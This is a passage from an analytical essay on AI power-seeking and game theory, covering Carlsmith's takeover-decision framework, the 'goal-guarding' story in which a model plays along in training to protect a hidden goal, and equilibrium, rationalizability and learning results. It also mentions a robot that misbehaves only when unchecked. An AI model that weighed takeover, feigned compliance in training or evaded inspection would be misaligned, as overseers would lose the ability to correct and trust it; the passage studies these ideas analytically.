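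An AI that meets all these conditions still has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best plan that doesn't involve takeover, which Carlsmith calls the *best benign alternative*. He lists five factors that determine this preference. A later version of his framework separates an AI's motivations from its options, which makes it easier to see how much each factor depends on the AI's goal.

| Factor | Supplied by the goal | Supplied by beliefs or circumstances |
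|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much the AI values the best benign alternative | What that alternative is |
| Ambition | How much it values the situation after a successful takeover | What that situation would be |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes acts such as lying or killing | Which of those acts the plan requires |
| Chance of success | Nothing | Its own abilities and other agents' defences, as it estimates them |
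| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes the results of a failed attempt | What others would do to it |

Other agents' responses affect every entry in the right-hand column. Other agents can offer the AI better or worse alternatives, resist it, leave it only ruins to rule, or punish it for trying. Carlsmith compares being given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it with nuclear weapons to take it. You could want the kingdom very much in the first case and not at all in the second.

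As a rough formula, though Carlsmith doesn't commit himself to one this simple, an AI with a chance *p* of success attempts a takeover if

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × aversion to failure > satisfaction.

In the later version, Carlsmith applies the framework to an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values having the money while on the run at 30, lying and stealing at −5, failure at −40, and her present life at 10. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 40 = −7.5, which is less than 10, so she keeps her job. She would make the attempt only if she put her chance of success above 77 per cent. If she valued lying and stealing at −25 instead, she wouldn't try even if she were certain to succeed,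 because success would be worth only 5.

The classic argument for expecting a takeover, which Carlsmith finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, assumes that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. This assumption makes most of these entries irrelevant. Failure would be so unlikely that the AI's aversion to it would hardly matter, and at least one path would probably avoid whatever the AI is inhibited from doing. Even a slight preference for the world after a takeover would then be enough for the AI to attempt one. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips would therefore take over the world even if its goal were to make only one.

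Without that assumption, the details matter again. Carlsmith remarks that a takeover attempt would look much less appealing if it had even a one per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. Having other goals would also make it less appealing. Someone who wanted both to make one paperclip and to spend the week with her family would probably stay at home and accept being slightly less sure of the paperclip. Carlsmith also thinks a weaker AI's inhibitions could matter more, because it would have fewer paths to choose from, and that even fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough to instil them.

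In the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that takeover looks unattractive even to an AI that shares none of our values. He said it could sell its work and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, whereas a violent attempt would use up a lot of resources, could fail, and would give everyone else, including other AIs, a strong motive to resist. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the framework already covers this argument, as a claim that the best benign alternative is good. Another reader guessed that such AIs would value that alternative at close to zero, because he expected almost no overlap between their values and ours.

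Barnett's reply depends on what an AI could legally buy and keep, while the other reader's reply depends on what the AI wants. An AI that only wanted paperclips might be content with a legal paperclip business. An AI that wanted to use all of Earth's resources to make paperclips could get those resources by trade only if everyone else was willing to sell. Pointing out that power is useful for most goals can't settle either argument.

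### Guarding a goal during training

People can also respond to an AI by changing what it wants. Developers usually do this with *stochastic gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters so that it would score better on its training tasks. Each stretch of behaviour that they score is an *episode*. Some researchers worry that a model with a goal that reaches beyond the episode would perform well mainly to keep training from altering that goal. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls this the classic goal-guarding story and divides it into three premises:

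- The model's goal will typically do better if agents that pursue it survive and have power in the future.
- If the model aims for a high score in training, the goals that survive will be ones it would want to see promoted. If it doesn't, it will want this less.
- Those goals will end up with enough power, and with a high enough probability, to justify the strategy.

Only the first of these follows at all directly from having a goal. The other two are predictions about what training will do and what will happen to the model afterwards. The model also has to know that it is in training.

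Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible as long as the future agents would have power. A model that wants paperclips should be just as satisfied if another system makes them, so the premise isn't about the model's own survival. It doesn't apply to a model that cares only about the current episode, because such a model has no reason to care what its successors want. It also holds only "typically", because other agents may treat an agent better or worse depending on its goals, which can give the agent a reason to change those goals.

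Carlsmith doubts the strong version of the second premise, which says that a model's goals stop changing altogether once it aims for a high score. The argument for it is that the model already uses its abilities for the best possible goal, so training will only improve those abilities. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years because a trillionaire will give her billions to donate. Throughout that time, a machine adjusts her brain to make her better at stacking. She tries her best from the first day, so the argument implies that her values won't change. But it seems more likely that she would come to value well-stacked bricks for their own sake.

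The strong version assumes that a model's goal is separate from its abilities. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith contrasts this "clean" arrangement with a "messy" one, in which goals, habits, tastes and skills are tangled together. For example, suppose two people apply for a job on a factory farm. One is a soft-hearted animal-rights advocate who plans to donate his wages, and the other simply loves the work. The advocate will probably be worse at the job however hard he tries, because he can't help handling the animals gently. Training that made him more efficient would probably also make him less compassionate.

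Katja Grace gave Carlsmith a further objection, which applies even if goals and abilities are separate. Suppose a model performs well in training because it wants to make paperclips later. A model that wanted to make staples later would perform just as well, for the same reason. Since both goals lead to the same score, training would not preserve one over the other, and the paperclip goal could drift into the staple goal. A model that foresaw this would have nothing to gain by performing well in training.

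The paperclip model then has to predict what other versions of the same model would do. If the staple model would also see the problem and stop playing along, it would score badly, and training wouldn't produce it. The paperclip model would then have a reason to play along again. But the staple model could reason the same way and play along too, which would remove that reason. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this in detail. He thinks the story probably works for all such models or for none, and guesses that a model that expected its goal to drift like this wouldn't play along.

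A looser version of the second premise allows goals to change a little. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into one that wanted only blue paperclips, the original might still be fairly pleased, since blue paperclips are paperclips. The brick-stacker, by contrast, would not be pleased to leave the desert caring only about bricks. A model might also accept a large change if it expected training to change it even more when it performed badly. So the looser version can survive the objections, but only if the model expects the change to be small, or smaller than it would otherwise be.

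The third premise is a version of the choice in Carlsmith's later framework. Suppose a model values its goal's eventual success at 100, expects training to leave it with a goal whose success it would value at 60, and sees a 10 per cent chance of gaining the power to achieve that later goal. Playing along is then worth 6, so the model should pursue its current goal openly if doing so is worth 8. If it had the same final goal but put the chance of power at 20 per cent, playing along would be worth 12 and would be the better choice. A model with the same final goal that disliked deception might refuse to play along at either probability.

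All three premises also assume that the model makes long-term calculations of this kind and acts on them. Carlsmith notes that a model can get high scores without such calculations, by learning habits that work on its training tasks. Planning for power after training may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts well enough to win reliably, and its wins can be explained without assuming that it plans for anything after the games.

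## What an agent's payoffs settle in a game, and what they leave open

A paperclip model that tries to work out what a staple model would do is in effect playing a game with it. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a utility for every player in every combination of actions. An agent that knows only its own goal knows only its own utility in each combination. That is enough to pick an action in some games, but in others it doesn't rule out any.

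### Actions that are never worth taking

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent doesn't need to predict its partner's choice here, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects.

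An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action, or some random mixture of actions, has a higher expected payoff whatever the others do. A mixture can dominate an action even when no single action does. Suppose a courier earns 3 by waiting at the door its customer will use, nothing by waiting at the other door, and 1 by leaving the parcel at a depot. Neither door dominates the depot, because the customer might use the other door. But a courier that tosses a coin to choose a door earns 1.5 on average whichever door the customer uses, so the depot is strictly dominated.

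According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), an action is strictly dominated exactly when no beliefs about the others' choices would make it a best response. An agent can therefore rule out the action without any model of the others, and nothing it later learns about their choices will change that. This is the closest a game comes to supporting the strict claim. Two agents with the payoffs above will both defect, even if their beliefs about their partners differ, provided that both maximise expected utility and neither thinks its choice affects its partner's.

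That last condition can fail. An AI system may face a partner trained with the same algorithm on the same data, and may think the partner will probably make the same choice. If it expects a match with probability *m* whichever action it takes, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 4(1 − *m*), so cooperating is better when *m* is above two thirds. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which the agent's choice counts as evidence about its partner's. In causal decision theory that evidence doesn't count, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the agent should defect even against a perfect copy. Two agents could therefore agree on every payoff and probability here and still act differently because they use different decision rules.

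### A guarantee without a prediction

In most games, dominance doesn't determine an agent's choice. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails on a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The matcher's better choice is therefore whichever side the opponent shows.

The matcher can still guarantee that it breaks even on average, even against an opponent that knows its strategy, by showing heads at random half the time. No other strategy guarantees as much, since an opponent who knew that the matcher favoured heads could always show tails.

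The matcher can work this out from its own payoffs and the rules because the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the matcher can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind. One player can guarantee itself at least that much on average, and the other can keep it from averaging more.

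The guaranteed strategy is not always obvious from the payoffs. If the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, its safest strategy is to show heads only one time in three, even though matching on heads wins more. It then earns 1/3 on average whatever the opponent does. If it showed heads half the time, it would only break even against an opponent who always showed tails.

But the strategy with the guarantee may not be the best response to a particular opponent. In the original game, if the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, the matcher gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round by always showing heads, and nothing by mixing evenly. The matcher can't work out from its own payoffs that the opponent favours heads. It has to learn that from watching the opponent or from knowing how people tend to play.

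Using that knowledge is also risky, because if the opponent notices and switches to tails, the matcher loses 1 a round until it changes its strategy. Suppose the matcher thinks the opponent will either carry on as before or always show tails. Always showing heads is then better than mixing evenly only if the opponent is more than 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, likely to carry on. An agent that cared only about its worst case would mix evenly however confident it was that the opponent would carry on.

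Preparing for the worst makes more sense in a zero-sum game than in other games, because the opponent is trying to bring the worst about. The coffee robot can guarantee itself 8 coffees out of 10 by leaving its off switch alone. But its owner isn't trying to minimise coffee, and if the robot had good evidence that she was on holiday, settling for the guarantee would mean two fewer coffees.

### When the best action depends on trust

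In a *stag hunt*, two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p* and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. Stag is better only when *p* is above 3/4. At 0.8, the hunter expects 3.2 from stag, and at 0.7, only 2.8. The payoffs determine this threshold, but not whether *p* is above or below it.

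Knowing that the other hunter has the same payoffs doesn't help much. She will hunt stag if she thinks the chance that you will is above 3/4, so to predict her choice you have to estimate how likely she is to be that confident in you. Her confidence depends in turn on how confident she thinks you are in her. Hunting stag is the right choice for both hunters if both expect it, and the same is true of hare, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

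The hunters don't care what happens to each other, but the same problem arises even when two agents have exactly the same goal. In the game Hi-Lo, both players get 2 if they both choose "high", 1 if they both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing high is best for a player who thinks the other will do so with probability above one third. Most people would choose high without hesitation, but low is the best response to a partner who will choose low. If Ann is sure that Bob will choose low, and Bob is sure that Ann will choose high, then Ann chooses low, Bob chooses high, and they both get nothing, even though each made the right choice given their beliefs.

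People often solve such problems by convention. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged where. Two New Yorkers go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, so both pairs usually meet. If a New Yorker has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice. All four people want only to meet, and the matched pairs choose the same place because they share a background, which isn't part of that goal.

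### Working from the other agent's payoffs

An agent can often rule out more of its own strategies if it knows the others' payoffs and believes they are rational. For example, once the coffee robot works out that staying away is strictly dominated for its owner, it can rule out disabling its off switch.

Bernheim, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), and Pearce, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), independently developed a general account of how far this reasoning can go. Bernheim assumes that players treat one another's choices as uncertain events, and that it is *common knowledge* that they all follow Savage's axioms of rational choice, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For simplicity, he also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best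 response to beliefs that are consistent with these assumptions. Those beliefs must give the other players only actions that they could justify in the same way.

In the next table, a smuggler and a patrol each choose one of three mountain passes, and the smuggler's payoff comes first. The numbers come from an example of Bernheim's, with one action removed for each player, but the story is new.

| | Patrol north | Patrol middle | Patrol south |
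|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler north | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Smuggler middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Smuggler south | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium has both the smuggler and the patrol in the middle. But the smuggler can justify going north by expecting the patrol to go south. The patrol would go south if it expected the smuggler to go south. The smuggler would go south if he expected the patrol to go north, and the patrol would go north if it expected the smuggler to go north, which is where the reasoning began. The cycle can repeat forever without anyone making a mistake, so either player can justify going north or south.

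All three passes are therefore rationalizable for both players. Although each knows the other's goal completely and has no doubt about the other's rationality, neither can rule out any of the three. Bernheim adds that if they kept to the outer passes and were equally good at outguessing each other, they would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each gets in equilibrium. In his view, whether someone plays the equilibrium or tries to outwit the opponent is a question of psychology.

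The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that strategic situations need no special kind of rationality. He says other agents' acts, like the weather, are "just facts about an uncertain world". Other agents' utilities matter to an agent only because, together with its beliefs about their rationality, they help it predict what those agents will do. On this view, a coffee robot's knowledge of what its owner wants has the same status as a delivery agent's knowledge of whether a bridge is open.

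With three or more players, an agent may also need beliefs about whether the others' choices are correlated. In an example from the encyclopedia, Charles can in effect bet on which of two actions Ann will take, winning 3 if he is right, or bet that her choice will match Bob's, winning 2 if it does. If he thinks their choices are independent, the bet on a match is never the best one. If he is sure their choices will match, and thinks either matching pair is equally likely, that bet is worth 2 and each bet on Ann is worth 1.5. Someone dealing with two copies of the same AI model might have good reason to expect their choices to match, but would need to know that they were copies.

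### What it takes to reach an equilibrium

Game theorists often predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players would have to know for that prediction to be safe. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then the players' actions form an equilibrium, because each is responding as well as possible to the rest.

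Players who choose at the same time rarely know one another's actions, so the main results concern *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player assigns to the others' actions. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The stag hunt shows why. If each hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 0.6, and each knows the other thinks so, then each can work out that the other will hunt hare, because 0.6 is below 3/4. That contradicts the 0.6. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid a contradiction: both hunters are certain of stag, both are certain of hare, or both put the chance of stag at exactly 3/4. These are the game's three equilibria, and in the last one the players randomize.

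So even this much knowledge doesn't settle which equilibrium the hunters are in. It rules out inconsistent expectations, but the happy pair and the suspicious pair remain equally well justified. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs.

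The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Aumann and Brandenburger remark that players can always reach an equilibrium by accident. An equilibrium also doesn't require much confidence in the other player's rationality, which they illustrate with the payoffs of Hi-Lo. Rowena and Colin each know that the other will choose low, so both choose low and get 1 each when they could have had 2. Colin is rational, but Rowena thinks there is an even chance that he is choosing irrationally. She still chooses low because she knows that he will.

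Critics have asked how players could form correct beliefs about choices that nobody has yet revealed. One answer the encyclopedia mentions is that history, evolution or culture may supply them, particularly in coordination games. This is reasonable for two New Yorkers heading for Grand Central, but less convincing for two AI systems from different companies that have never met, unless their training has given them similar conventions or they can learn about each other as they play.

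### Nearly aligned agents with a terrible equilibrium

If outcomes depend so much on what agents expect of one another, perhaps the remedy is to give all of them nearly the same good goal. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which this fails. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service, and each chooses a quality *q* for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about this overall quality. Each agent's utility is

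overall quality + ε × (1 if its own part is the worse one, 1/2 if the parts are equal, 0 otherwise).

The agents thus mostly share people's goals, but each gets a small extra reward, ε, for doing less than its partner. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, qualities are whole numbers from 0 to 7 and ε is 4. The table gives the payoffs for four of the eight levels.

| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
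| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could get 10 by dropping to 6, since it would lose one point of quality and gain two points of bonus. Choosing 7 is never a best response. If the other agent might choose 6 or 7, 6 is better, and if the other agent will certainly choose less than 6, it is better to match the highest level that agent might choose. Once both agents rule out 7, the same argument rules out 6, then 5, and so on until only 0 is left. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and 0 is the only rationalizable choice, though it gives people the worst possible service.

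The agents would still end up at 0 if qualities ran from 0 to 1,000 and the bonus stayed at four points, even though their utilities would never differ from the overall quality by more than 4. The result depends on the bonus's size relative to one step in quality, not to the whole scale. If ε were 1 and qualities were still whole numbers, undercutting a partner would gain an agent half a point of bonus but lose it a whole point of quality, so both agents could safely stay at 7.

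The argument also relies on what the agents believe about each other. A rational agent rejects 7, but to reject 6 it has to know that its partner is rational too. Getting down to 0 takes seven eliminations, and every one after the first requires another layer of knowledge about the partner's reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its partner will choose 7 and a 20 per cent chance that it will choose 0. Its best choice is then 6, which is worth 8 on average, compared with 3.6 for 0. Two agents with these mistaken beliefs would provide a service of quality 6.

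Such luck might not last if the agents could learn. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own utility would converge to 0. An agent whose partner keeps choosing 6 will learn that 5 gives it a higher payoff, and its partner will then learn that 4 is a better response to 5.

The trouble can also arise when alignment is perfect. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the same game could describe two agents, each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, if the groups' interests differ slightly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) contains a related theorem about people who delegate their choices to AI agents. Even if every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal, a game with two players and two actions can have a single equilibrium in which the principals lose almost all of the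 difference between the best and worst results for them.

Repeating a game makes better results possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect forever. If both do this, and a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now, neither gains by defecting. But mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium, and so are a vast number of other patterns. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this as a problem for designers, because two agents might each play their part in the equilibrium they prefer, and the resulting pair of strategies might not be an equilibrium.

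### Can an agent learn about others from reward alone?

An agent that can't deduce what others will do might learn it by trial and error. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could be enough to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. These include social intelligence, which they define as the ability to understand and interact effectively with other agents.

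"Reward is enough" argues that maximising reward will produce social intelligence if the environment demands it, without a separate goal of understanding others. From a single agent's point of view, other agents are part of its environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them will typically collect more reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has a reason to mislead other animals about where it has buried its nuts, and a robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen has a reason to encourage young children to make less mess.

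Silver and colleagues think this approach can improve on equilibrium. An agent that learns from its opponents can take advantage of their mistakes, as the matcher did against the player who favoured heads. If it can't tell in advance what kind of opponent it faces, it needs a strategy that works reasonably well against every kind. If the others are also learning, it may need to bluff or act at random so that they can't exploit it.

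Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis. He argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain many of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, including social intelligence, and calls the attempt to explain them this way a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. Another published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to using a single number as the reward and deals with rewards that have several components. For a courier, one component might count parcels and another might count lies. Adding them together would require deciding in advance how many parcels a lie is worth.

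Silver and colleagues argue that reward and a rich environment together produce an ability, and they note that what an agent needs to know depends on where it lives. An early human in the Arctic had to know about polar bears, and one in Africa about lions. What an agent needs to know also depends on its partners. A reward-maximising hunter among people who hunt stag nine times in ten will learn to hunt stag, which earns 3.6 on average. Among people who hunt stag half the time, stag earns 2 on average, and the hunter will learn to hunt hare. In both cases the reward gives the hunter a reason to learn about its neighbours, but it can learn what to expect only from the neighbours themselves.

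Silver and colleagues also say that the best achievable reward is unique, whereas a game can have several equilibria with different values. Their claim about reward is true as long as the environment, including how other agents respond, is fixed, but it is less helpful when the other agents are also learning, because each agent's best strategy then depends on what the others end up learning. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how quickly reinforcement learning works, and they accept that one could construct environments in which it fails.

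### Practising against oneself

Their main example of success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself (*self-play*). Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. From this it learned openings, tactics and when to play safe, and the same method worked for chess and shogi.

These are all two-player zero-sum games, where it matters much less whom an agent practises with. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, any equilibrium strategy in such a game is as good as any other. If self-play gets close to one, the agent is guaranteed nearly the equilibrium payoff on average, against people as well as copies of itself, even if it has never met their style of play. It may still miss chances to exploit a weak opponent.

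Coordination games offer no such protection. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can each keep left or right. They earn 1 if they both keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. One self-play run might train its robots to keep left and another might train its robots to keep right, and both pairs would score perfectly in training. But a robot from one run would collide with a robot from the other every time. If a task involves five such conventions, and each run settles each of them at random, the chance that two runs produce the same five conventions is 1 in 32.

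Self-play can also settle on a convention that is bad for everyone. If two untrained agents in the stag hunt start by choosing at random, stag earns each of them 2 on average and hare earns 3. Both shift towards hare, which makes stag even less rewarding. But in Hi-Lo, a random start favours the better equilibrium, since high earns 1 on average and low earns 0.5. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms have tended to learn mutual defection in experiments on repeated games, even though cooperative equilibria exist.

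Before chatbots became common, researchers tested in several games how well self-play agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but considerably worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people, although the reward for serving a dish was the same.

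The following year, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. Agents from separate self-play runs gave hints in private codes and scored badly when paired with each other. Hu and colleagues then changed the training so that agents couldn't rely on arbitrary conventions, such as using one colour rather than another as a signal. The new agents did better with independently trained partners and, in a small trial, with people. This remedy doesn't need human data, but it does rely on the fact that strangers won't have agreed on a code.

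Diplomacy, a board game about controlling Europe, allows a closer comparison because it has two-player and seven-player versions. With seven players, each needs some support from others to do well. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents on versions that don't allow conversation, using no human data. In the two-player version, which is zero-sum, their agent played better than people. In the seven-player version, its style of play was incompatible with that of agents that had started by learning from human games.

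## Whether rational agents can predict one another

If agents can't predict one another from their payoffs, they might learn to by playing together for long enough. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that they will, under certain conditions. The players repeat the same game forever, see every action the others take, and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the strategies the others might be following, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every round. It always does whatever is best given its current beliefs. Players don't have to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

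Every player's prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives a nonzero probability to the strategies the others are actually following. This condition is demanding, but when it holds, the players' predictions become accurate and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, or at least a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a trivial amount by switching.

An agent that gives the truth a small prior probability learns more slowly, but it still learns. An agent that gives a probability of one half to an action that was certain has made an error of one *bit*. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite a theorem that an agent's expected total error, even over an endless game, is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the prior probability it gave to the truth. Against an opponent that never randomises,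 an agent that gave the truth one chance in a thousand can make a one-bit error at most nine times in the whole game. With one chance in a million the limit is 19 times, and with no chance at all there is no limit.

Experience of this kind covers only the situations that come up. A robot might leave its off switch alone because it believes its owner would scrap it for touching the switch. It never touches the switch, so nothing it sees contradicts the belief. In the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer first studied, such mistakes do limited harm, because some Nash equilibrium would produce nearly the same play. Their later work showed that this no longer holds when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, and a mistaken fear can then keep an agent following a bad strategy forever.

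### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small case in which the condition holds. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each is sure that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but will defect permanently if its partner defects first. An agent with these beliefs does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect permanently. This plan has the same form as the strategies the other agent considers possible, so both priors contain a grain of truth. Eventually, the agents either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

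Now suppose each agent also thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. After both defect, it could be worth cooperating once to see whether the partner cooperates in response. No strategy on the list does that, so an agent's best plan may now be one the other agent hasn't considered.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategy to the list may not solve the problem. Once the second agent takes the first agent's new strategy into account, its own best strategy changes. The first agent then has to add that strategy to the list, which changes its own best strategy again, and the process may never stop. The agents need a *fixed point*, a list that already contains the best strategies for agents who believe in that list.

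Rational agents can't start by considering every strategy another agent might use, because there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability. A prior can cover every strategy that a computer program could carry out, but the agent that makes the best use of that prior follows a strategy outside it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has this problem. It considers every environment that a program can simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans perfectly on that basis. No program can do all of this, so the environments AIXI considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which can't be true of both agents when each is part of the other's environment.

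The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the trouble isn't confined to particular lists. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result, no set of strategies for a game like matching pennies can meet all of these requirements:

- Each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
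- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains one that doesn't, and that only ever takes actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each agent always has a nearly best response within the set.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young illustrate the problem with two players of matching pennies who care only about the current round. Each believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose the matcher started out thinking every bias equally likely, and its opponent has shown heads in four of the first ten rounds. The matcher now puts the chance of heads at 5/12, so it shows tails for certain. Its opponent reasons in the same way and also makes a definite choice in nearly every round, so both players are wrong to believe that the other is tossing a coin.

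### How acting on a prediction can falsify it

Foster and Young's 2001 theorem makes no assumptions about the players' priors and applies even to players who aren't Bayesian. In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day, and A wins if the pennies match. If the prize is always a dollar and both players care only about money, each can predict that the other will toss a fair coin, but not how it will land.

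The prizes then change. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these.

For ten days B has alternated, starting with tails and ending with heads, so A predicts tails and, being rational, decides to show tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and shows heads. A's prediction fails because A acted on it. Whenever both players' predictions lead them to definite choices, one of the predictions must be wrong, since A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ.

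Both players can be predicting well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other expects it. A strictly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the first ten days have led B to think that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then willing to randomise only if

0.127 × *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buy shake),

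where *u* is B's utility for each result. If B's utilities could be any real numbers within some range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. B's prediction could have been different if the ten days had gone differently, but there are only 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million. The probability that B's tastes satisfy any one of a million such equations is still zero, and so is the probability that they ever will on any later day. On every day, then, at least one of the players is predicting badly.

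James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about later rounds, which is harder because patient players can respond to each other in complicated ways that involve no randomness and might be predictable. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. They then add a small random amount to each payoff, once, before play begins. The players know the probability distribution of these amounts but see only their own. If the amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. This holds for any learning rule based on the actions the players observe. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts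 shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

The proof assumes that both players predict well and derives a contradiction. Each can get about zero on average by tossing a fair coin, and their payoffs in each round add up to about zero, so neither can expect to win much in the remaining rounds. If one player were almost sure to show heads, the other would foresee it, win that round, and toss a coin in every later round, earning more than either player can expect. So both must randomise in every round of a stretch that can be as long as we like. A player that does this must be indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout. For a long enough stretch, the payoffs that make a player indifferent have a total probability of zero.

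An outside observer may still find regularities that the players miss. Suppose each player of matching pennies uses the other's past frequency of heads as a forecast and responds to it. In the long run, both show heads about half the time, as in equilibrium. But in almost every round, each player makes a definite choice while the other forecasts something close to a coin toss.

The theorem matters most where an agent loses by being predictable. A robot that wants to misbehave exactly when nobody is checking, and an inspector who wants to check exactly when it misbehaves, are in much the same position as A and B. In a stag hunt, prediction can instead reinforce the predicted behaviour, because a hunter who foresees that the other will hunt stag has a reason to hunt stag too. The argument also depends on exact optimisation. Agents that tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equal in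 value could randomise without satisfying any equation, although they would no longer be perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense.

### Programs that can ask about themselves

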